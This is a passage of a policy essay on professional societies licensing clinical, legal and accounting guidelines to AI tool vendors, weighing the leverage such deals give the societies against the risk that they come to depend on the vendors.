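On an optimistic reading, these deals give professions leverage that regulators have not provided. A society that licenses its guidelines can attach conditions. The Fleischner Society, for example, could require a tool to show the full follow-up range of six to twelve months for a small lung nodule, rather than only six. It could also ask the vendor to update the tool within a fixed number of days after a guideline changes, or to let the society test each new version. A vendor that ignored the terms would risk losing the right to use the guidelines and the society's name. This would be quicker than waiting for a regulator, and people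 who know the subject would set the conditions.

A professional society's leverage depends on how easily the vendor could do without it. American copyright law protects the wording of a guideline but not the facts or ideas in it, so a vendor that lost its licence could often still tell doctors, in its own words, to repeat a scan at six to twelve months. A single society is also only one of many suppliers. A journal with decades of exclusive research articles has more leverage, but it rarely decides what the standard of care should be.

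A less hopeful reading is that the deals make professions dependent on vendors. A society may come to rely on the fees. If doctors stop visiting its website and read its guidelines mainly through one app, ending the deal would hurt the society's influence more than the vendor's business. The society might then hesitate to publish a critical test of the product or to recommend a competitor.

The JAMA study of how clinicians use OpenEvidence had three authors from the company, which also pays the journal's network to license its articles. These ties are not evidence that the licensing deal affected the decision to publish, but a reader who wants an independent judgment of the tool has to take them into account.

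The terms of such deals are usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell which reading fits a particular deal. It would help to know whether the society can inspect and correct answers that use its guidelines, how much of its income comes from the vendor, and whether it can license the same text to others. A society with correction rights, several licensees and a free copy of its guidelines online would be in a position to end the deal. One with an exclusive deal and no right to check the answers would be endorsing defaults it had never seen.

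Law and accounting differ in who owns the material that vendors need. In the United States, private publishers control the largest collections of annotated case law. Harvey, for example, has a content agreement with LexisNexis. The bar has little of comparable value to withhold from vendors. The AICPA owns the copyright in its auditing standards and requires permission to reproduce them. In return for permission, it could require vendors to use the labels from its examination criteria. Any tool that quoted a standard would then have to mark which of its suggestions come from the vendor.
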